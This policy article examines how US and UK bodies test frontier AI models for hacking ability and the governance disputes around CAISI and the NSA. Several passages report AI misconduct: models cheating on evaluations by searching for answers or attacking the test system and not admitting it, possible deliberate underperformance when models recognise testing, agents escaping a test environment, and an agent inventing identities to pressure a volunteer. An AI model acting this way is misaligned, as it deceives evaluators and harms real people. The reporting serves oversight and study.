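| Flaws for which it built a complete exploit | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the American ExploitBench score and GLM-5.2's zero from CAISI's charts. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent without completing any exploits, so the score evidently includes credit for partial progress. A tester could therefore get a different result by basing a threshold on the score rather than on complete exploits.

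Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models had finished it in six and seven. The one success shows that Kimi K3 could do it, but ten attempts are too few to show how reliably. By the usual exact method, one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3 to 45 percent.

CAISI's charts show 95 percent confidence intervals. CAISI also places models on a scale of overall hacking ability, where a 400-point increase means ten times the odds of solving a task. Kimi K3 has a wider interval on this scale than the other models because its position is based only on ExploitBench. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited the tests the two institutes could run.

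### Zero Energy

UK AISI then built harder ranges. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, it reported that two OpenAI models solved the hardest one in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

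Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive research, and has stronger security than The Last Ones. The designers did not plant a route to the goal. They told the models what to achieve but not how, and the models had to do their own security research. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

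UK AISI published a long list of caveats. It had disabled the models' safeguards, which normally block dangerous requests. The network had automatic protection on its computers but no security staff to respond to an attack. One built-in Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. Real companies also have employees, cloud services and old equipment, which can make a network easier or harder to attack.

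One problem was a mistake in the router's settings, which let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The models still had to defeat the internal defences, but the result is weaker evidence that they could break into such a company from outside. UK AISI deserves credit for disclosing the error.

### Tasks, tools and computing budget

A model's score can vary widely with the type of task. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, an AI security company that also works with UK AISI, reports that the model averaged 100 percent on simulated network attacks but 52 percent on evading detection. A tester who left out the evasion tasks would have reported near-perfect results.

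The age of the tasks can also affect the score. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench but only 39 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have picked up information about the older ones during training. The scores alone can't show how much each explanation contributes.

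Testers also choose the software the model works through and how much help it gets. In one version of Lee and Brumley's test, the software occasionally prompted the model, for example to keep going or to submit what it had. With these prompts, GPT-5.5 reached the middle tier of milestones on 22 flaws instead of 13. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, with more runs ending early because of technical failures. When Lee and Brumley gave GPT-5.5 OpenAI's own coding tool, it completed its only exploit, and the average run cost $10 instead of $51.

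Testers usually limit the computing budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In UK AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The Decoder reports that no model AISI tested had solved The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped every run at 20 million could have concluded that none of them could solve it.

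A tester can have a legitimate reason to set a low token limit. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that UK AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task when it tracks progress over time. The limit makes old and new models comparable, because without it the newest would solve almost every task. UK AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what the newest models can do. Someone could therefore mistake a figure produced for comparison for an estimate of the most a model could achieve.

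The unit a tester chooses for the limit can also favour some models. Lee and Brumley allow 300 turns, each a round of thinking plus one action, because a spending limit would penalise expensive models and a time limit would penalise those on slow servers. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an academic range, allows 500 rounds. Results under these limits are hard to compare with UK AISI's.

### How many attempts?

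Suppose a government restricts any model that can solve at least half of a set of 20 hacking tasks. One model has a 20 percent chance of solving each task in a single attempt, and its attempts are independent. If the tester allows *n* attempts and counts a task as solved when any of them succeeds, the chance of solving a given task is:

*p* = 1 − 0.8ⁿ

With three attempts, for example, the chance that all three fail is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so the chance of at least one success is 0.488. The chance of crossing the threshold is the sum of the probabilities of solving exactly 10 tasks, exactly 11, and so on up to 20. The probability of solving exactly *k* tasks is C(20, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)²⁰⁻ᵏ, where *p* is the chance of solving each task and C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tasks from 20.

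| Attempts per task | Chance of solving a task | Expected tasks solved | Chance of reaching 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 4.0 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 49% | 9.8 | 55% |
| 5 | 67% | 13.4 | 97% |

The restriction almost certainly won't apply to the model if the tester allows one attempt, but almost certainly will if the tester allows five. If the tester instead reported the average success rate per attempt, the result would stay near 20 percent regardless of the number of attempts. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts usually help less than in this example.

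Lee and Brumley score a model on the best of three runs, while UK AISI averages five attempts at each task in its comparison of open and closed models. The average better predicts the result of a single attempt. Counting the best attempt makes more sense if an attacker can keep trying, and at $168 a run many could afford to. But on a defended network a failed attempt may alert the security staff, so attackers can't always retry as freely as a model in a test.

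### Safeguards and cheating

A test with the safeguards off shows what a model could do for someone who got past them, while a test with them on shows what an ordinary customer can get. CAISI disabled the American models' safeguards, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The comparison is therefore a reasonable measure of ability, but it overstates how much hacking help the public could get from the American models.

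For an open-weight model, the result without safeguards matters more, because anyone who downloads the model can remove them. Testers also have to decide whether a refusal counts as a failure. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, refused a few of UK AISI's tasks, the testers ran those tasks again. A developer who wanted a low score could leave the safeguards on and count every refusal as a failure.

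Cheating can inflate a score. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model UK AISI checked for cheating in its hacking tests attempted it at least some of the time. Some searched the internet for answers or attacked the computer running the test. Asking the models afterwards did not reliably reveal what they had done, so UK AISI's staff review transcripts by hand. To their knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated their published results.

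This gives the tester discretion like that of the Pentagon's scoring conferences, which decide which failures count. A model that exploits the testing software has broken the rules but has also shown some hacking skill. Checking also takes time, so a tester under pressure to finish before a model's release may let some false successes through.

### The threshold and what the tester publishes

Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model's rating can depend heavily on how a threshold is worded. A model is "Critical" if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Before the release of its Astra model, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that level.

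Whether GPT-6 Astra meets this definition depends partly on the meaning of "hardened". Irregular found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. UK AISI found that it could take over a network with hardened services every time. Both findings can be right because the testers used different targets, but a certifier could cite either one.

Weak testing leads to more restrictions if a model counts as dangerous until tests rule that out, and to fewer if it counts as safe until tests show otherwise. In the second case, a tester who wants the model released has a reason to stop early.

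After the test, the tester still decides what outsiders can check. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) noted that CAISI did not name the leading American models it compared with Kimi K3. Readers therefore can't tell whether the average includes a model that scored close to Kimi K3, or whether a different selection would have changed the gap. There may be good reasons to withhold the names, but the gap was the main finding. Lee and Brumley, by contrast, published their code and all the transcripts for public models.

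Testers don't control how others summarise their results. The five-hour figure in Constantin's (2026) headline, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, is about a third of the median time.

### What differs from weapons, cryptography and drugs?

An AI model can change within weeks while keeping its name. UK AISI first found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. A newer version solved it in six of ten. That difference alone could be luck, since two equally good versions would produce a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five. But the newer version also solved a second range that no model had solved before.

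A cryptographic certificate covers an exact version of a product, and a certificate for an AI model would need to do the same. It would also have to specify the model's tools, because better tools can raise a model's ability even if the model doesn't change.

A finding about the gap between models can go out of date just as quickly. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, three months after Kimi K3. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, on three new ranges, K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a leading American model from June.

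The Army can give a rifle to a tester to take apart, but an AI developer usually keeps its model and controls the connection through which outsiders reach it. For ExploitBench, Anthropic ran its own Claude models and sent the results and transcripts to the benchmark's creators to verify. When UK AISI studied cheating, it did not have full access to the written reasoning of two OpenAI models. Open-weight models avoid this problem, but attackers can download them as soon as outside testers can.

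Hacking ability has no equivalent of FIPS 140, and the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, each decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. Even an automatically scored benchmark depends on how its designers define success. Lee and Brumley's top milestone requires an exploit to run the attacker's code on the browser engine's main thread, which also runs a web page's own code. They say a rival benchmark, ExploitGym, also accepts indirect routes that theirs would reject, and they consider ExploitGym's rule more appropriate for some questions.

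Unlike a missile or a drug, a model may also recognise that it is being tested. Models that probe the testing software for answers are already acting on that knowledge. A model could instead do worse on purpose, for instance if it had learned in training that high scores lead to restrictions. Testers would then underestimate its ability, and allowing more attempts or a larger budget might not help.

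Finally, hacking ability makes a model both useful and dangerous. A model with a high score can help defenders find flaws in their own systems and help attackers find the same flaws. A drug's effectiveness, by contrast, counts in its favour, even if the drug has side effects. A developer may want a high score to attract security customers and a low one to avoid restrictions, so knowing its interests isn't enough to predict which way it would tilt a test. The same is true of a government agency that wants to use the model.

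The tests can also do harm. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine hacking evaluation. They discovered that AI agents, models that act by themselves with software tools, had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. The testers had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters to find out what the models could do. Cutting off the internet would make such tests safer, but the results could then understate what a real attacker could do with the same model.

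## Which government bodies test frontier AI models for hacking ability?

The United States has two arrangements for testing how well AI models can hack. CAISI, a small unit of the Commerce Department, runs unclassified tests under voluntary agreements with developers. In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump told the NSA, the Treasury and the government's civilian cyber-defence agency to build a second, classified set of tests. Neither arrangement lets the government demand a model or stop its release, though the Commerce Department found a separate way to do that ten days after the order. The UK AISI has no power over developers either, but it has far more money than CAISI and publishes much more of what it finds.

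### What is CAISI?

CAISI began in November 2023, under President Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute. It belongs to NIST, the agency that certifies cryptographic modules. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* made CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and gave it the lead on "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that might threaten national security, including hacking.

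Testing continued after the change, which Lutnick presented as a break with regulation. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements in 2024, which the department later renegotiated. In May 2026 it announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the original agreements did not provide for public transparency, so the public saw only what CAISI chose to publish.

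Gold reported for CNN in *'It feels like early COVID'* that CAISI had about 30 staff and a budget of less than $15 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* breaks that budget down into $10 million from Congress and $5 million from a government technology fund's $10 million loan, which is spread over two years. About a third of the budget is therefore temporary.

CAISI's staff have a strong reputation, but no statute sets out its duties, and neither the companies nor the rest of the government has to act on its findings.

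### What does the executive order require?

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the work to the Treasury secretary, the NSA's director and the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, with a deadline of 60 days.

Clause (a) requires them to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for AI models' hacking ability and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They must consult the Commerce secretary, through NIST's director, and several White House officials. The order does not mention CAISI.

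The same clause gives a decision to the NSA's director, who must consult the White House's National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and Pentagon officials. NIST is not on this second list.

The order's wording is unclear about what the director decides. The sentence "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA" follows a phrase about determining the threshold, so it could refer to the threshold, the status of each model, or both. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, interprets it as a decision about each model and expects the process to work as "a classified intelligence function". In a letter published by his office, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, instead described the director as deciding when to share the assessments (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The law firm's interpretation makes more sense, because somebody has to decide which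 models are covered and the order names nobody else.

Clause (b) calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can do three things:

- Ask the government whether a model under development is covered.
- Give the government access to a covered model for "up to 30 days" before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- Help the government choose those partners, which would use the model early to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

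The 30 days are a maximum, so a company could offer three days. The period ends when the company releases the model to partners, which may be well before the public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it over concerns that it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The order has no provision for testers who need longer, so the developer can presumably go ahead with the release.

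Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies therefore cannot base such a requirement on section 3, but section 5 expressly preserves the powers they have under other laws.

Under the order, the three agencies set the standard and run the tests, the NSA's director certifies, and no one acts as gatekeeper. The order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it leaves unclear who would do the technical work of building a benchmark. CISA had little capacity to help because the administration had cut its staff by a third, and the Brennan Center doubts that the Treasury has the expertise to lead.

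### What is known about the framework?

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework had been "complete by the deadline" of 1 August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The benchmark and the threshold are classified. The White House also decided not to publish the framework, although it is unclassified. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," the official said.

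Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people the White House briefed the next day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining those capabilities or risks. This definition seems both narrower and vaguer than the order's, which depended on hacking ability alone.

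The government has to keep the models in high-security environments, limit which employees can use them and log who does. Officials asked for versions as close to release as possible, which is sensible when a model can change within weeks. Several officials, rather than one agency, would take part in each review. This arrangement is compatible with the order if the NSA's director still makes the final designation, but that detail isn't in the published accounts.

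The framework leaves out open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after their release. One reason is that Chinese developers have little incentive to seek the American government's approval. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at a lobbying firm, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that a voluntary scheme was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two Chinese models.

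That does not explain the exclusion of American open models, which the administration wants to promote. On the day of the briefing, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said he wanted American open-source AI to be the preferred choice of "planet Earth", according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Open models were also less capable than the best closed ones, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) noted. Both are good arguments against banning open models but weaker arguments against testing them before release, because a developer can't take back the weights after people have downloaded them.

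In September, a second Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that people at the August meeting still did not know who in government would review their models. It said the White House had not let them scan or photograph the framework, so they were working largely from memory. One source summed up the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies, "you know what I mean". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

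Cairncross argues against formal rules because AI moves too fast, saying a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the process. Detailed test requirements probably would become outdated quickly, but the government could still publish who decides, how a company can object and what happens after 30 days, none of which depends on the latest model. Secrecy may also reduce participation. *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, a Semafor article, reports that people in the industry said companies outside the briefings might stay out because they did not know enough about the framework.

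### What happened to CAISI in 2026?

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct CAISI. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. The department's account, reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), is that Burns was still "in the onboarding process" when it instead picked Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. An official said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

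On 5 May CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The page disappeared a few days later. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) cites a source who said CAISI's staff had to take it down and got no explanation. Gold's sources said the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with the coming executive order. They also said the White House told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and kept it out of interagency meetings.

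By then officials were fighting over who should test AI. On the day of CAISI's announcement, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House's cyber office was working on a plan for the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments used them. Kevin Hassett, the President's economic adviser, suggested that future models might go through a process "just like an FDA drug", but other officials quickly played this down.

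There was a reasonable case for both the NSA and CAISI. The NSA has deep hacking expertise and can test with secret information that CAISI can't use in its unclassified work. Supporters of CAISI told Gold that it was the only agency with the right staff, and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work. Much of the industry also preferred CAISI, which already had the agreements. The two agencies were working together, so the dispute was mostly about who would be in charge.

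The order largely settled that in favour of the security side. A week after Trump signed it, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's summary, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause came amid concern that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials objected that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", but that doesn't explain why CAISI had to stop publishing.

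The security concern has some merit, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker, but it is a less convincing reason to withhold scores. Senator Budd, who supported the NSA's involvement, asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

The pause was not complete, because CAISI published its assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI in July. Officials were probably worried mainly about reports on American models. Kimi K3 was Chinese, its developer was about to release it to everyone, and the results showed an American lead. An August letter from Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, cites the Kimi K3 assessment but also refers to reports that CAISI could not publish model assessments (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna complained more specifically that CAISI no longer published findings on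 propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although it was supposed to publish them "as appropriate" under Trump's own AI plan.

Fall left in July, after three months. The department confirmed on 20 July that he was resigning, and an official said that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, according to Axios' July *Scoop* (2026). The department's April statement to Mitchell had called him simply "the next Director". Khanna's letter says in one place that Fall "resigned" and in another that, according to public reports, the White House "abruptly ousted" him. Its footnote offers little support for the second version, because it cites a Wall Street Journal article from June, before Fall left, and the Transformer article, which still describes him as CAISI's lead. The evidence for a resignation is better, though the White House may have pushed him out.

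NIST's new director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but there still wasn't one in November.

By October the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump adopted "Super Intelligence" as the official term for AI. That month a White House official said three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report in The Information. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. The White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to help manage CAISI, which makes the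 move sound less like a takeover.

On 8 November the Associated Press, relying on two former officials, reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report "informally" to a White House office and that CAISI had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics feared that the White House would alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the President could bring CAISI more prominence and money. That is possible, but one of the men its officials were due to report to had helped to stop its reports in June.

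None of these changes needed a vote in Congress. CAISI had only the kind of protection that Hegseth easily removed at the Pentagon's testing office, and it lacked that office's statutory right to report to Congress.

### How did the government block Anthropic's models?

On 12 June the Commerce Department's export-control bureau ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all foreign nationals. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, with more safeguards. Anthropic took both offline.

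In Gold's account, the ban came before the executive order, but the Brennan Center's analysis of 16 June dates it to the previous Friday, ten days after Trump signed the order. The new testing process could hardly have been running by then. The bureau apparently acted because another company had warned it that foreign adversaries could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic called the government's actions overblown and not based on technical facts.

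A government tester could have helped settle that disagreement. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that Fall briefed officials on its capabilities or was briefed on them. But it also reports that the evaluations seem to have had little influence.

The outcome depended more on people the President listens to, including the former AI adviser David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. CAISI did not publish its results, so outsiders can't tell whether the results supported the ban.

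Gold reported that the White House also pressed OpenAI around that time to limit GPT-5.6, then its strongest model, to government-approved partners. OpenAI called the approach unsustainable. The government eventually relented in both cases, and the companies released their models widely. According to Transformer, CAISI had only a peripheral role in the OpenAI decision too.

The executive order set up tests that models did not have to pass, and the export controls imposed restrictions without requiring a test. Clause (c) did not prevent the controls, because the bureau used its existing powers instead of section 3. A company deciding whether to join the voluntary framework now has to consider what the government might do if the company stays out. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors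 de facto licensing regime". That is a fair worry about the order and the export controls together, though it overstates what the order does on its own.

### How does UK AISI compare?

Britain set up its institute in 2023, the same year as the American one. Published comparisons of their budgets differ, mainly because they count CAISI's money differently. The Associated Press put CAISI's $10 million from Congress at about an eighth of the British budget, which implies about $80 million. Transformer included the loan, which brought CAISI's total to $15 million, and put the British budget at almost six times that, or a little under $90 million.

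| | CAISI | UK AISI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money per year | About $15 million, including a temporary loan | Roughly $80 million to $90 million |
| Staff | About 30 | More than three times as many |
| Power over developers | None; voluntary agreements | No direct regulatory powers |
| Publication | Largely stopped after June 2026 | Regular reports, including on its own accidents |
| Ties to security agencies | Works with the NSA | Works with the National Cyber Security Centre |

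On 4 August, while the White House was briefing companies on a framework that they could not photograph, UK AISI published its account of the July accident in its hacking tests, which had affected 10 of 122 runs, according to Nextgov. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

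According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is some evidence that UK AISI does more useful work, but developers choose what to include, and CAISI may have reported findings to them privately.

UK AISI has ties to the intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, and a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became UK AISI's interim director in September 2025. The institute can therefore draw on people who understand hacking without giving them control over what it publishes. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has also served as the prime minister's AI adviser, which gives the institute access to the top of government but makes its influence depend on the prime minister's interest.

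## Should the NSA both use these models and judge them?

The NSA has good reasons to test AI models for hacking ability, but those reasons don't show that its director should have the final say on the results. The agency probably knows more about hacking than any other part of the American government. But it also wants the best models for itself, breaks other countries' codes, and sometimes keeps software flaws secret so that it can use them. Nobody has documented a case in which these interests distorted its judgement of a model, though outsiders would have trouble recognising one because the government keeps the benchmark and the threshold secret.

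### How does the NSA use the models?

The NSA's two main jobs are spying on foreign communications and protecting sensitive government systems. Joshua Rudd, who now heads the agency, described both in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Additional Prehearing Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd*. The director also leads US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. Rudd defended this combination, arguing that one commander can set priorities for both organisations. It also means the official who decides which models are covered leads two organisations that could use them against foreign networks.

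The best official evidence that the NSA uses such models comes from its deputy director, Tim Kosiba. According to Defense One, he said that the agency wanted access to all of them and that "we're going to take advantage of that", but he did not say which models it already had. A national security directive from June required defence and intelligence agencies to give their staff the most advanced models without delay. The NSA must therefore quickly adopt the kind of model that its director has to judge.

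Public knowledge of the NSA's use of Anthropic's Mythos comes mainly from the press. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, the agency was reportedly among the first 40 organisations to get a preview. It tried the model on its own systems first. eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* described how the agency then looked for flaws in Microsoft's software and compared Mythos with its other tools.

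The evidence of offensive use is less clear. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* relayed a June report that the NSA was using the model for offensive purposes. In August, current and former officials gave the New York Times a more limited account, saying the agency was using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to evaluate how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The work on foreign networks is at least preparation for attacks, but TechRepublic notes that it was unclear whether anyone had used the model in a live operation.

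The NSA also had better access than CISA, the main civilian cyber defense agency. In April, CISA still could not use Mythos, although some other agencies could, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

### What is the case for letting the NSA judge?

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the top models. That is too strong, since CAISI also tests them. But NSA staff who break into real networks should be better than most people at judging whether a simulated network is realistic.

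The agency's secrets would also improve the tests. It knows a lot about what foreign spies look for and which American systems they try to break into. Flaws it has kept secret make excellent test questions, because they can't have appeared in a model's training data. A public benchmark loses this advantage as its answers spread.

The NSA can also test models in secure facilities. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes how OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in the summer of 2026 and broke into outside companies' systems while trying to complete an evaluation. A classified network with no internet connection should make such an accident less likely. Secure facilities also make it harder for a foreign government to steal an unreleased model.

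If the NSA finds a dangerous ability in a model, it can start protecting classified systems at once. In June, Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed this to Rudd. Capacity relays a more cautious account from the Associated Press, whose source said the model had found certain vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily exploited them in that time. Even by that account, the defenders learned of vulnerabilities that needed urgent attention.

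These are good reasons to involve the NSA. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for spy agencies not to have early access, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role*, but he also wanted a role for the Commerce Department. Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, similarly argues that intelligence agencies should help assess models but should not "own model assessment entirely", partly because the NSA lacks expertise in biological and chemical weapons. That objection about expertise is weaker against the executive order, which covers only hacking.

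The best argument for letting the director decide is that the decision is narrow. An army that judges its own radio wants it to pass, but the NSA's test measures how capable a model is and has no pass mark, and the order doesn't let the director stop a release. The Navy's reactor programme also shows that a technically strong user can be a good judge. However, the Navy's own sailors would be among the first to suffer from a bad reactor, while a model that the NSA underrated might do its damage outside the agency, for example at a hospital.

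### Which way could the NSA's interests push it?

| What the NSA may want | Which way this would push its judgement | What would reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New models as early as possible | Towards labelling a borderline model as covered | Another tester runs the same tasks and finds some covered models weaker than uncovered ones |
| To keep using a model it relies on | Towards leaving that model uncovered, if officials expect the label to bring restrictions | The NSA demands higher scores before it labels the models it uses |
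| To keep a software flaw secret | Towards leaving the flaw out of the assessment, which makes the model look weaker | The raw records contain flaws missing from the assessment, and the software's maker never heard of them |
| A convenient threshold | Down, to get access to more models, or up, to spare a favoured one | Officials moved the threshold after seeing a particular model's results |
| To hide its own knowledge and methods | Towards sharing less, even if the score is accurate | An inspector with clearance finds that the agency withheld results that contained no secrets |

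The first two interests conflict. Early access under the White House order applies only to covered models, so a broad definition gives the NSA early access to more models. But the agency can also lose access when the government restricts a model. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 because of the export controls in June, according to Defense One. NSA staff who remember this might hesitate to call the next model dangerous.

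The June controls are not evidence that the NSA misjudged Mythos 5, since press accounts disagree on why the government imposed them. Some describe a warning about weak safeguards, while the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) reported suspicions that a group linked to China had gained access to the model.

A developer is unlikely to notice a biased decision because the government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, said a company can decline to hand over its model but "can't decline the label", according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. The order also doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI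 Executive Order*. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as NIST.

Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, because a company that knew the test questions could train its model to fail them. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials keep the tests classified but publish a rough measure of computing power or capability, so that developers at least know whether their model is under review.

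Even someone who saw every decision might not be able to detect bias from the numbers alone. Suppose that eight models come close to the threshold in one year. The NSA uses four of them, and its director labels four of the eight as covered. There are 70 ways to choose four models from eight, so if the agency's use of a model did not affect the label, the chance that none of its four models got the label would be 1 in 70. That result would look suspicious. But the chance that at most one of them got the label would be 17 in 70, or 24 percent. A fairly strong bias could therefore look like chance, and an investigator would need the raw results, drafts and messages to detect it.

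### Did the NSA ask companies to stop research on cryptography?

The NSA very probably asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI research on cryptography. Reuters reported on 6 December 2026, citing two anonymous sources, that the three companies had done so at the agency's request. Geo News carries the report under the title *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Anthropic had reportedly held back since October, and Google's work had reportedly come to a near standstill in November.

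The sources said that the NSA was also considering rules for future work:

- People in the AI industry would need American security clearances for sensitive research on cryptography.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption algorithms.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking discovery.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

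VandeHei separately reported that the administration had asked for a pause, though it was unclear whether every company had agreed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly defended the government's right to decide how such research is done and who sees it. On 8 December the NSA responded that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). But it did not say whether it had asked the companies to pause or narrow their research (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026).

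The NSA's involvement has a reasonable defensive explanation. The companies had told both the NSA and CAISI that they were making faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The NSA said in a statement to Lotz (2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*) that foreign spies were targeting the companies' "models, research, and people".

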